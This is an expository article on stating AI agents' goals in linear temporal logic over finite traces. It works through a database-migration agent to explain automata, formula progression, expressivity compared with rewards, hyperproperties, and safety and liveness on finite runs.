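# Specifying AI agents' goals in temporal logic over finite runs: what it can and cannot guarantee

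## Stating an agent's goal as a formula about a run

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for stating requirements on a sequence of events that ends. Its formulas combine the ordinary connectives of logic (and, or, not) with a few operators about time, such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Each formula is either true or false of a given step-by-step record of what happened. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, lists uses including planning, business process modelling, checking programs as they run, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies LTLf to a newer case, agents built on large language models, with formulas serving as contracts for the agent's session.

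Take a software agent whose job is to move a company's data from an old database to a new one. The company wants the agent to finish the migration. It does not want the agent to delete the old tables before making a backup. And if the service goes down along the way, the agent has to bring it back. As a formula:

F m ∧ (¬d W b) ∧ G(o → F r)

Here m stands for "migration finished", b for "backup made", d for "old tables deleted", o for "outage" and r for "service restored". Roughly, the formula is true of a run if the migration eventually finishes, the old tables are not deleted until the backup is made, and whenever there is an outage, service is eventually restored.

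### Runs, traces and policies

A *run* is the sequence of states and actions that the agent and its environment produce from start to end. For the migrating agent, a state might consist of the contents of both databases, the status of the service and the result of the last command. The agent's actions are the commands it issues.

The formula refers to states only through *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about one moment of a run. A *labelling function*, which is a rule or program, determines which propositions are true in each state. Applying it to every state in the run gives the *trace*, a list with one set of true propositions per step. Whether the formula is true depends only on the trace, so a wrong label can make the verdict wrong.

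In the migration example, the propositions mark events. The proposition b is true at the step in which the agent completes a backup and false again afterwards, and the other four work the same way. This choice matters because if r stayed true once the service had come back, a single restoration would count as the recovery from every later outage.

Labelling functions range from trivial to laborious to write. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to follow temporal formulas, uses coloured regions as propositions in its navigation tasks, so the labelling function only checks where the robot is. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that must reach an object, confirm that its ID is H123 and check that it weighs less than 10 units. Someone normally has to write code for each of these conditions, including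 a lookup in an inventory database. Olivieri and colleagues object that most work treats this code as a black box, which invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret. They instead write the arithmetic into the formula itself. The contracts for language-model agents do something similar when they compare the number of calls or tokens against a bound.

An agent's actions do not always have the expected effect; a command to restart the service may fail. The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

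A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. Guo and colleagues define it as a function of the current state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a function that takes the whole history of states and actions so far and returns a probability for each available action. Temporal goals need the broader definition because the right action can depend on what happened earlier. For example, the agent may delete the old tables only if it has made a backup. If nothing in the current state records whether it has, a policy without access to the history cannot make deletion depend on the backup.

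A policy and an MDP together generate runs at random. The *satisfaction probability* is the probability that such a run satisfies the formula. For a policy π, a formula φ and a run τ, Guo and colleagues write it as

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E<sub>τ∼π</sub>[1[τ ⊨ φ]],

where the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies" and the bracketed term is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the migrating agent causes exactly one outage per run, and that one outage in a hundred is permanent. Its satisfaction probability is then at most 0.99, however well it handles everything else.

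### Why a formula and not a reward

Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent learns to maximise the expected sum of these numbers, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. According to the reward hypothesis, some reward function can in principle capture any task. Olivieri and colleagues note that finding this function is difficult in practice and often relies on heuristics. This is partly because, as Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, rewards work best when every outcome has a value in a common unit such as money or time, and it is hard to say how bad scuffing a wall is compared with dropping a clean fork.

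They also give a small example in which no sensible penalty works. An agent chooses between two actions. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state, such as a collision with a wall, for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes it to the goal without passing through a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it puts the agent in a bad state it can never leave. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. By that standard a₁ scores zero and a₂ scores 1 − p, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

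A designer could try to get this behaviour with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8 per step. Action a₁ is then worth 0.64 − 0.8r. Action a₂ is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, because the discounted penalties of an agent that is stuck forever add up to 4r. If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes a₂ the better action. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.2r for a₂ and 0.8r for a₁, so raising r increases a₁'s advantage. The designer could then make a₂ the better action only by rewarding the agent for hitting walls.

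The corresponding formula, "no bad state until the goal", is the same for every p. It also adds memory. The penalties above depend only on the agent's current state, so they are the same for a first collision as for a tenth. If the agent keeps one extra bit that records whether it has ever hit a bad state, and reaching the goal is rewarded only while that bit is clear, then for every p, a₁ has value 0 and a₂ has value 0.64(1 − p). An LTLf formula can be translated into an automaton, a finite-state machine that supplies this kind of memory.

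The example is contrived, as Littman and colleagues partly admit, but the limitation is general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for each of three ways of defining a task, there are tasks in particular environments that no Markov reward function (one that ignores the history) can express. The result does not apply to rewards that depend on the history, so it is not an argument against rewards in general. Littman and colleagues consider rewards an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to specify what it should do, and they propose temporal logic as a layer in between.

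Guo and colleagues object to stating goals in natural language because it can be ambiguous, as the migration task shows. "Delete the old tables after making a backup" may or may not require the agent to delete anything. The formula ¬d W b removes this ambiguity, because an agent that never deletes the tables satisfies it.

Stating a goal as a formula also has a drawback, because very different runs can satisfy the same formula. G(o → F r) is true whether an outage lasts two minutes or two days, provided that the service comes back before the run ends. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTLf in which formulas take values between 0 and 1, partly because a true-or-false value gives a learning agent so little information.

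### From programs that never stop to tasks that end

The logic began as a way to reason about programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) observed that the classical approach to program correctness applied only to programs with a distinct beginning and end, which are correct if they compute the right output. It left out operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation" and which are correct if they keep responding properly to requests. He reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another is guaranteed to follow. In today's notation, his operating-system example is G(request → F grant), which has the same form as the outage clause of the migration formula.

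The resulting logic is called linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are true or false of infinite traces, so it suits programs that are meant to run indefinitely.

A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one satisfying a goal condition, which constrains only the final state. Researchers in AI planning adopted linear temporal logic (LTL) to also constrain how the plan gets there, and they call such requirements temporally extended goals. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) gives the example of a bank of elevators in which a passenger going up should travel only upwards after boarding, and no elevator should pick up an ordinary passenger while a VIP is left waiting on the same floor.

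LTL is defined over infinite traces, but a finite plan generates only a finite one. Planning researchers most often handled this by treating the last state as if it repeated forever. Bauer and Haslum defend this as reasonable because classical planning assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world. Other researchers in planning and business process modelling evaluated the formulas directly on the finite trace.

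In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi remarked that the AI literature had hardly discussed the difference between reading formulas over finite and infinite runs. They named the existing finite reading LTLf, kept the syntax of LTL, and studied it as a logic in its own right. They based their case on how people in AI were already using the formulas. The finite reading fits agents well because a migration ends in success or failure and, as Adalat and Belardinelli point out, training episodes in reinforcement learning have finite length.

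### The operators

The steps of a trace are numbered from 1 to n, and φ and ψ stand for any formulas. The following conditions define when a formula is true at step i. They are De Giacomo and Vardi's, except for the step numbering and the weak until. A formula is true of the whole trace if it is true at step 1.

| Formula | True at step i exactly when |
|---|---|
| p (a proposition) | p belongs to the set at step i |
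| ¬φ (not) | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ are both true at step i |
| φ ∨ ψ (or) | at least one of φ and ψ is true at step i |
| φ → ψ (if … then) | φ is false at step i, or ψ is true there |
| X φ (next) | i < n, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j ≤ n |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j |
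| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true at step i, or G φ is |

De Giacomo and Vardi start with only propositions, ¬, ∧, X and U, and define the rest from them. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

Some of the conditions differ from everyday usage. "Eventually" includes the present, so F φ is true at any step where φ is. X φ is always false at the last step, since no next step exists; a weaker "next" is true there instead. φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens, although the English word "until" often doesn't require that. Weak until removes this requirement. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) glosses φ W ψ as φ holding until either ψ holds or time ends. The migration formula needs W because, with U, an agent that left the old tables alone and never made a backup would violate it.

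The clauses of the migration formula are standard patterns. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali) lists the patterns of DECLARE, a language for modelling business processes, including existence (F a), precedence (¬b W a, "b only if a has happened before") and response (G(a → F b)). Precedence and response also appear in the same form in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of patterns for LTL over infinite traces.

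### Checking runs by hand

The table below gives the traces of three possible runs of the migrating agent. Empty braces mark a step where none of the five propositions is true.

| Run | Trace | F m | ¬d W b | G(o → F r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly migration | {}, {b}, {o}, {r, m}, {d} | true | true | true |
| Early deletion | {}, {d}, {b}, {m} | true | **false** | true |
| Late outage | {b}, {o}, {r}, {m}, {o} | true | true | **false** |

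In the orderly migration, m is true at step 4, so F m is true at step 1. For the backup clause, b is true at step 2 and d is false at step 1, so ¬d U b is true, and so is ¬d W b. The deletion at step 5 doesn't violate this clause because it comes after the backup. The outage clause requires "if o then F r" to be true at every step. It is true at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 because there is no outage, and at step 3 because r is true at step 4. All the clauses are true, so the run satisfies the formula.

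The agent that deletes early finishes the migration, never causes an outage, and makes a backup at step 3. But ¬d U b requires d to be false at steps 1 and 2, and a weak until can otherwise be satisfied only if d never happens. Both conditions fail because d is true at step 2.

In the run with the late outage, the agent makes its backup at once and finishes the migration at step 4. The service goes down at step 2, is restored at step 3, and goes down again at step 5. Because the run ends there, the operator F evaluated at step 5 covers only that step, and the earlier restoration (r) does not count. The formula is therefore false, but it would have been true if the run had continued for one more step with r true.

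An agent might run one script that both makes a backup and deletes the old tables in a single step. The trace is then {}, {b, d}, {m}, and the whole formula is true of it. The definition of "until" requires d to be false only at the steps *before* the one where b is true, so the deletion can happen in the same step as the backup. The trace doesn't record the order of commands within the script. If the deletion came first, the old tables are gone and the backup does not contain them.

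There is more than one way to close this gap. The planning language PDDL3 has a constraint called "sometime-before", which Bauer and Haslum translate as ¬α W (¬α ∧ β). Here that gives ¬d W (¬d ∧ b), which requires a step with a backup and no deletion before any deletion. The script violates this formula, but so does a harmless script that makes the backup first and then deletes within the same step. DECLARE instead assumes that exactly one task happens at each step. Backup and deletion then cannot coincide, but someone has to make sure that each step really contains only one task.

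The company that deployed the script may have lost its data to an agent that satisfied the formula. Whether a policy satisfies a formula, on every run or with some probability, is a separate question from how sure anyone can be of the answer. A proof about a model of the environment gives a different kind of assurance from a thousand test runs. Neither shows whether the formula expresses what its author intended. Greenman and colleagues make this point about synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from a formula. Given a well-formed but incorrect formula, synthesis produces a system that behaves as specified, whether or not anyone wants that behaviour. A proof that the migrating agent satisfies its formula on every run would also hold for the runs with the script.

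## What such formulas can and cannot express

Every LTLf formula has a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. A DFA has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state and some of which are accepting. A rule gives the next state for every current state and every set of true propositions. The DFA goes through the trace once and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Checking a trace against a formula therefore takes only a fixed amount of memory, so LTLf cannot express a requirement that would take unlimited memory to check.

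### An automaton for the migration formula

The formula for the migrating agent, F m ∧ (¬d W b) ∧ G(o → F r), has three clauses, each with its own small DFA.

| Clause | State | Accepting | Change of state | Left to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F m | unfinished (start) | no | to "finished" on m | F m |
| | finished | yes | none | true |
| ¬d W b | guarded (start) | yes | to "free" on b; to "failed" on d without b | ¬d W b |
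| | free | yes | none | true |
| | failed | no | none | false |
| G(o → F r) | no open outage (start) | yes | to "open outage" on o without r | G(o → F r) |
| | open outage | no | to "no open outage" on r | F r ∧ G(o → F r) |

Running the three automata side by side on the same trace checks the whole formula. Each state of the combined automaton consists of one state from each of the three, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. A combination is accepting if all three of its states are accepting.

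In four of the 12 combinations, the backup clause has failed. Nothing later in the run can undo this, so the four can merge into a single dead state, which leaves nine states. No two of these can merge, because some continuation of the trace leads to acceptance from one and not from the other. For example, even after the migration, whether the agent has made a backup determines whether a deletion at the next step ruins the run. Two of the nine states are accepting. In both, the migration is finished and no outage is open, but the agent has made a backup in only one. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, note that merging indistinguishable states takes polynomial time and that the smallest DFA is unique.

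On the orderly migration from the previous section, {}, {b}, {o}, {r, m}, {d}, the automaton stays in its starting state for one step. It then moves to "free" at the backup and to "open outage" at the outage. Step 4 takes it to an accepting state, and the deletion at step 5 changes nothing. On the trace with the late outage, the automaton is in an accepting state after step 4, but the outage at step 5, the last step, moves it to a non-accepting state. The script that backs up and deletes in a single step takes the backup clause from "guarded" to "free", so the automaton has the same gap as the formula.

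The automaton also makes a policy simpler. For this formula, its nine states summarise everything in the history that matters, so a policy that takes the current states of the environment and the automaton as input needs no other memory. A developer can also use the automaton to generate rewards when training the agent.

### Rewriting the formula step by step

The last column of the table gives, for each state, the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Formula progression* computes these formulas without building an automaton. It takes a formula and the propositions true at the current step, and returns a formula about the remaining steps. Progression must ensure that a trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the trace without its first step satisfies the returned one (*On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, 2024).

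Progression works because each temporal operator splits into a part about now and a part about later. F φ is true now if φ is true now or F φ is true at the next step. G φ requires φ now and G φ at the next step. φ W ψ requires either ψ now, or φ now and φ W ψ at the next step. Progression replaces the propositions in the "now" part with true or false and simplifies the resulting formula.

In the orderly migration, the first step leaves the formula unchanged. After the backup at step 2, F m ∧ G(o → F r) remains. The outage at step 3 adds the obligation F r, giving F m ∧ F r ∧ G(o → F r). Step 4 satisfies both F m and F r, leaving G(o → F r), which step 5 does not change. When the run ends, any remaining F has failed, while any remaining G or W is satisfied. Only a G remains here, so the run satisfies the formula.

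If a second outage begins before the service is back, the literal result contains F r twice. Such repetitions would accumulate without limit, so implementations treat equivalent formulas as the same formula. In *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026), each automaton state is a class of equivalent formulas, and the procedure generates only the states that can arise from the original formula.

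Progression also handles goals that arrive mid-run. Suppose that during the outage the company also asks the agent to send a report at some point. The new goal starts from the current step, but the old one must take account of what has already happened, so the agent's task becomes the progressed migration formula together with "eventually a report". De Giacomo and colleagues found that a progressed formula can be exponentially larger than the original. Its smallest automaton does not grow this way, because the original automaton, started from its current state, already accepts the right continuations. In their experiments, building a fresh automaton from the progressed formula each time a goal arrived was not competitive with keeping the old automaton and moving its starting state.

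### What LTLf leaves out and LDLf adds

LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic over finite traces. First-order formulas can quantify over steps, as in "for every step x with an outage there is a step y, at x or later, with a restoration". LTLf is also equivalent in expressive power to the *star-free* regular expressions, which are built from single steps by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. Finite automata and ordinary regular expressions can express more properties.

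Suppose the company wants a backup at every second step and allows extra ones in between. A three-state automaton can check this by switching between "odd" and "even" and failing if an even-numbered step has no backup. No LTLf formula is equivalent to this automaton. An LTLf formula can require steps with and without a backup to alternate strictly, but this forbids the extra backups. To allow them, the formula would have to track whether the step number is odd or even, and nothing in the trace marks this.

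De Giacomo and Vardi proposed *linear dynamic logic over finite traces* (LDLf) to fill the gap. It allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators: [ρ]φ is true if φ holds at the end of every stretch of the trace, starting from the current step, that matches the pattern ρ. The requirement then becomes

[true; (true; true)\*] b

The pattern matches one step followed by any number of pairs of steps, so the formula applies to steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. LDLf can express every regular property, meaning every property that a finite automaton can check. It has the same expressive power as monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of steps, such as the set of even-numbered ones. De Giacomo and Vardi considered regular expressions on their own too low-level for writing specifications, partly because they have no direct way to express "and" or "not".

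The difference is smaller in practice than it may sound. LTLf can count up to any fixed number, so it can express "at most three restarts". Some natural requirements cannot be expressed in either logic. For example, "as many restorations as outages" needs a counter with no upper limit, which no finite automaton has.

### The cost of working with formulas

Someone writing a formula for an agent may first want to know whether any trace satisfies it. This problem, *satisfiability*, is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf. An algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved this way. De Giacomo and Vardi show the hardness by encoding classical planning in LTLf. They write formulas for the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action. The conjunction of these formulas is satisfiable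 exactly when a plan exists.

Building a DFA can take much more computation. The standard method first builds a *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts if any sequence of choices works. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the DFA can be exponentially larger again because it has to track all the choices that are still open. Leaving aside constants, a formula of size n may need up to 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> states, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5. De Giacomo and colleagues report that this worst case is rare in practice. Conjunctions of simple patterns typically stay small, as with the migration formula, whose DFA has nine states.

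*Pure-past* LTL avoids one of the two exponentials. Its operators look backwards from the last step: O φ means that φ was true at least once, H φ that it has always been true, and φ S ψ that ψ was true at some step and φ has been true ever since. In this logic the migration formula is

O m ∧ H(d → O b) ∧ ((¬o S r) ∨ H ¬o)

A requirement in pure-past LTL looks back from the current step, for example by requiring that the migration has finished, that every deletion had a backup at the same step or before, and that there has been no outage since the latest restoration, or none at all. Because the past is already fixed at each step, an automaton only needs to store whether each subformula is currently true. With n subformulas this takes at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, or 32 for n = 5. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, note that pure-past LTL and LTLf express the same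 properties, and that the smaller automata for pure-past LTL also lower the complexity of synthesis. An author gets this benefit by writing the requirement in pure-past form from the start. Translating from either logic to the other takes at least exponential time in the worst case, so an author who already has a long LTLf formula may not benefit.

### Severity, risk and the comparison with rewards

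A formula in LTLf, LDLf or pure-past LTL sorts runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. If the migrating agent deletes the old tables without a backup, a formula requiring one is false whether the company loses a test table or its entire customer database. A designer can write several formulas and attach a weight to each, but then the weights, not the formulas, express how bad each violation is.

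Rewards can express degrees, but they cannot express some objectives that LTL can. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including LTL and discounted Markov rewards. They treat an objective as a ranking of policies, and LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula. One formalism can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking that the other can. By this test, neither LTL nor Markov rewards can express the other.

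An LTL formula is either true or false of a given run, which limits what it can express. In an environment without chance, a policy that does not randomise produces a single run from a given start, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1. No formula can therefore rank three such policies from best to worst, but a reward function can, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

Subramani and colleagues give two examples in the other direction. One, adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, fits the migrating agent well. Suppose the agent alternates between servers A and B, starting with either at random, and has two backup methods. The company wants a different method on each server and does not mind which goes where. To rank "method 1 on A, method 2 on B" above "method 1 on both", a Markov reward must be higher for method 2 than for method 1 on server B. To rank "method 2 on A, method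 1 on B" above "method 2 on both", it must be higher for method 1 than for method 2 on server B. No Markov reward can meet both conditions, but the formula (x ∧ X ¬x) ∨ (¬x ∧ X x), where x means "the agent uses method 1", gives the right ranking.

In the other example, an agent in a safe state has probability α of leaving it for good at each step. Over an infinite run, the agent satisfies "never leave" with probability 1 if α is zero and probability 0 if α is positive, since even a tiny chance eventually comes up. A discounted reward cannot reproduce this jump, because a very small α changes the expected sum of rewards only slightly.

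Subramani and colleagues prove these results for infinite trajectories, so not every result applies to LTLf. The jump at α = 0 disappears when runs have a fixed length. With α = 0.001 and 100 steps, the agent stays in the safe state with probability 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.90, and this probability approaches 1 smoothly as α shrinks. The two-server example still holds, because its argument about rewards also works for a run of two steps. The three-policy example also holds, because it depends only on formulas being true or false.

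They also consider only policies that ignore the history, although temporal goals often need memory. Their negative results still hold when policies with memory are included, but some of their positive results do not. If a formalism cannot produce a particular ranking of the policies that ignore history, it also cannot produce any ranking of all policies that agrees with that one.

Neither formulas nor rewards can express some attitudes to risk. Suppose a company accepts any policy whose satisfaction probability is at least 0.99 and is indifferent among them. Ranking policies by satisfaction probability puts 0.999 above 0.992, which is not what the company wants. Scoring runs differently does not help as long as the agent maximises the expected score, because shifting probability from a lower-scoring run to a higher-scoring one always raises the expectation, however likely the better run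 already is. The company has to state the threshold separately, as a requirement on the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that Markov rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks or most tasks with several objectives.

Whether this is a defect is debatable. A preference for thresholds violates the *independence* axiom of expected-utility theory, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. With a contractual target of 99 percent, the company prefers a policy with satisfaction probability 0.995 to one with 0.98. If a coin toss decides between each of these and a policy that always fails, the probabilities become 0.4975 and 0.49. Both are far below the threshold, so the company is indifferent. Subramani and colleagues raise this point against their own more expressive formalisms, noting that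 someone who accepts the axioms may have little to gain from going beyond a score for each run, though a company with such a target would probably disagree.

### Requirements that compare runs

An LTLf formula describes the run that happens. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that LTLf can express "if the agent takes this action, its precondition was true", but not "whenever the precondition is true, the agent is able to take the action". It also can't express "the agent can always still roll back the migration", because that concerns possible runs that may never happen.

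Checking requirements about secrets involves comparing runs. Suppose the database contains a secret bit, and the agent's output must not depend on it. For runs of a single step, let s mean that the secret is 1 and u that the output is 1. An agent that always outputs 1 has the traces {s, u} and {u}, and one that always outputs 0 has {s} and {}. Neither reveals the secret. An agent that copies the secret to its output has the traces {s, u} and {}, each of which also belongs to one of the harmless agents. So any LTLf formula, or other test of one trace at a time, that accepts every run of both harmless agents also accepts every run of the leaking agent.

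In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider coined the term *hyperproperty* for requirements of this kind. An ordinary property is a condition on a trace, and a hyperproperty is a condition on the set of all traces that a system can produce. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the logics for stating them. The basic one, HyperLTL, adds the quantifiers "for all traces" and "there exists a trace" to LTL. If q is a public request made at the start, the requirement on the agent's output becomes

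∀π ∀π′. (q<sub>π</sub> ↔ q<sub>π′</sub>) → G(u<sub>π</sub> ↔ u<sub>π′</sub>)

*Observational determinism* requires any two runs with the same request to have the same output at every step, whatever the secret. This is too strict for an agent that picks its words partly at random, because its output may vary for reasons unrelated to the secret. *Generalised noninterference* allows this variation. It requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret of one and the request and output of the other. But it restricts only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. If the agent outputs 1 with probability 0.9 when the secret is 1 and with probability 0.1 when it is 0, the requirement holds, but an observer can still make a good guess at the secret from the output.

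"The agent caused the outage" is also a comparison, between what happened and what would have happened without the agent. The classic definition of noninterference has this form: what an observer sees must be identical to what the observer would have seen without the other party's actions. With a for "the agent acts", one might try to rule out outages caused by the agent as follows:

∀π ∃π′. G(¬a<sub>π′</sub> ∧ (o<sub>π</sub> ↔ o<sub>π′</sub>))

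A formula that compares runs can require that for every run there is one in which the agent does nothing and the same outages occur. If the service can also fail by itself at any time, such a run always exists, so the formula holds even when the agent's command brought the service down. A better formula would compare only runs with the same chance events, and it would need propositions for those events. Alternatively, an ordinary LTLf formula can use a proposition "outage caused by the agent", but the labelling function then has to make the comparison.

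Several hyperlogics work on finite runs. *HyperLDLf* (De Giacomo, Montali and colleagues, 2021) adds HyperLTL's quantifiers to LDLf to check logs of business processes, where the interesting requirements may relate many cases to each other. The check manipulates DFAs and works if the log's traces form a regular set. *(Asynchronous) Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties on Finite Traces* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2025) presents a decidable logic that compares traces asynchronously, because two runs rarely proceed at the same pace. An agent may need one more step in one run than in another to produce the same output, and a step-by-step comparison would count this as a difference.

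The additional expressive power makes verification and synthesis harder. Given a finite model of the system, checking observational determinism takes little computation, but each alternation between "for all" and "there exists" in a formula can add an exponential to the computation required. Synthesis from HyperLTL is undecidable in general, even for formulas that use only "for all".

Monitoring is also harder, because a monitor can check an LTLf formula using only the current session's trace, but a leak may appear only when that session is compared with an earlier one. The basic algorithm that Finkbeiner describes stores every trace seen so far and runs an automaton on each combination. It uses a finite-trace version of HyperLTL in which the compared traces advance together and the comparison stops at the end of the shortest. So if the agent runs two steps longer when the secret is 1, and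 prints the secret in those steps, the formula for observational determinism is still true.

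## What changes because the run ends

The end of a run also affects requirements on a single trace. One more step can repair a violation of the outage clause, G(o → F r), but no later step can repair a violation of the backup clause, ¬d W b. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977. In his informal terms, a *safety* property requires that nothing bad happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens.

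### Safety and liveness

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction exact for infinite traces. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning after which every continuation violates the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. These terms are technical, so a safety property can describe unsafe behavior, such as "the agent never makes a backup."

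Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta (2025), in *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words*, keep both definitions but make the continuations finite. Under these definitions, F m is a liveness property, because the migration can always finish at the next step. G(o → F r) is also a liveness property, because one restoration settles every open outage. ¬d W b is a safety property, with a bad prefix that ends at the premature deletion.

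Safety has a simpler description on finite traces, where the safety properties are exactly the *prefix-closed* ones. A property is prefix-closed if, whenever a trace satisfies it, every beginning of that trace does too. Suppose that a trace satisfies a safety property but one of its beginnings does not. That beginning has a bad prefix, which is also a bad prefix of the whole trace, so the whole trace violates the property, which is a contradiction. Conversely, suppose that a property is prefix-closed and a trace violates it. No continuation of the trace can satisfy the property, because then the trace would satisfy it too, so the trace is itself a bad prefix and the property is a safety property. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (Fusco and Aldini, 2025) credits this result to earlier work.

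A formula's DFA shows whether the formula is a safety or liveness property. A state is dead if the automaton cannot reach an accepting state from it. The formula is a safety property if every state that is not dead is accepting, and a liveness property if no state is dead. The DFA for the whole migration formula has one dead state, and only two of its other eight states are accepting, so the formula is neither.

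Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Geatti and colleagues show that this also holds for every property of finite traces that a finite automaton can check. To get the safety part, they delete the automaton's dead states and make all the others accepting. For the migration formula this gives ¬d W b, because adding the step {r, m} to any trace that has not broken the backup clause produces a trace that satisfies the whole formula. The liveness part accepts the traces that satisfy the original formula and those that violate the safety part. The migration formula was already written as a safety part and a liveness part, since F m ∧ G(o → F r) is also a liveness property.

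### Two kinds of "next"

Some formulas change class when traces become finite. The simplest is X a, "a is true at the next step". On infinite traces it is a safety property, because a trace violates it only if a is false at step 2, and the first two steps are then a bad prefix. On finite traces, a run of one step also violates X a, because there is no step 2. Adding a step where a is true repairs this violation, so X a is not a safety property. It also fails the test for prefix-closure, since {}, {a} satisfies the formula and its prefix {} does not. X a is not a liveness property either, because no added steps can repair {}, {}.

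The *weak next*, N a, is true if a holds at the next step or if there is no next step. It is a safety property because a trace can violate it only by having a second step where a is false, and no later step can undo that violation. The ordinary *strong next*, X a, is equivalent to N a ∧ X true, where X true is the liveness property "there is another step".

X and N mean the same thing on infinite traces, so someone who has only written formulas for those has never had to choose between them. In *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) relate the two through the formula *last*, which is true only at the final step, so that N φ is equivalent to last ∨ X φ. In the notation used so far, last is short for ¬X true, or equivalently N false. Notation varies, and *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) writes the last step as "X false", which is correct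 only if X is the weak operator. With De Giacomo and Vardi's strong X, "X false" is never true.

In the migration example, the choice between X and N matters if the company wants the service back one step after every outage. G(o → X r) is a safety property on infinite traces but not on finite ones, where an outage on the last step violates it but a further step could repair the violation. G(o → N r) is a safety property on both, and an outage on the last step does not violate it. A formula is sure to be a safety property if it uses only weak next, "always", "release" (the dual of "until", and enough to define weak until), "and", "or", and negation directly in front of propositions. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) proves that this fragment can express every safety property that LTLf can.

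A strong next can also add requirements that its author did not intend. Suppose the company wants a check right after every backup and another backup right after every check. With c for "check made", it writes G(b → X c) ∧ G(c → X b). On an infinite trace, the agent can alternate forever. On a finite trace, every backup or check requires another step after it, so the agent can satisfy the formula only by making no backups and no checks. Bauer and Haslum discuss a formula of this form, which they take from work by Baier and McIlraith. De Giacomo and colleagues found a similar problem in DECLARE, where a standard pattern meant to stop task B from directly following task A also forbids A as the last task, because it uses a strong next where a weak one was needed. None of the pattern's informal descriptions mention this restriction.

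### "Always eventually" and "eventually always"

Let h mean that the service is healthy. On infinite traces, GF h requires the service to be healthy infinitely often, while FG h requires it to be healthy at every step from some point on. A service that alternates forever between healthy and unhealthy satisfies GF h but not FG h.

On finite traces, the difference between GF h and FG h disappears. GF h requires that, at every step, h is true then or later. No step follows the last one, so h must be true there, and that also satisfies the requirement at every earlier step. FG h requires h to stay true from some step until the end. That step can be the last one, so again h only has to be true there. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas therefore reduce to F(last ∧ h), "h is true at the last step". A four-step run passes if the service is healthy only at the last step, and fails if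 the service is unhealthy only at the last step.

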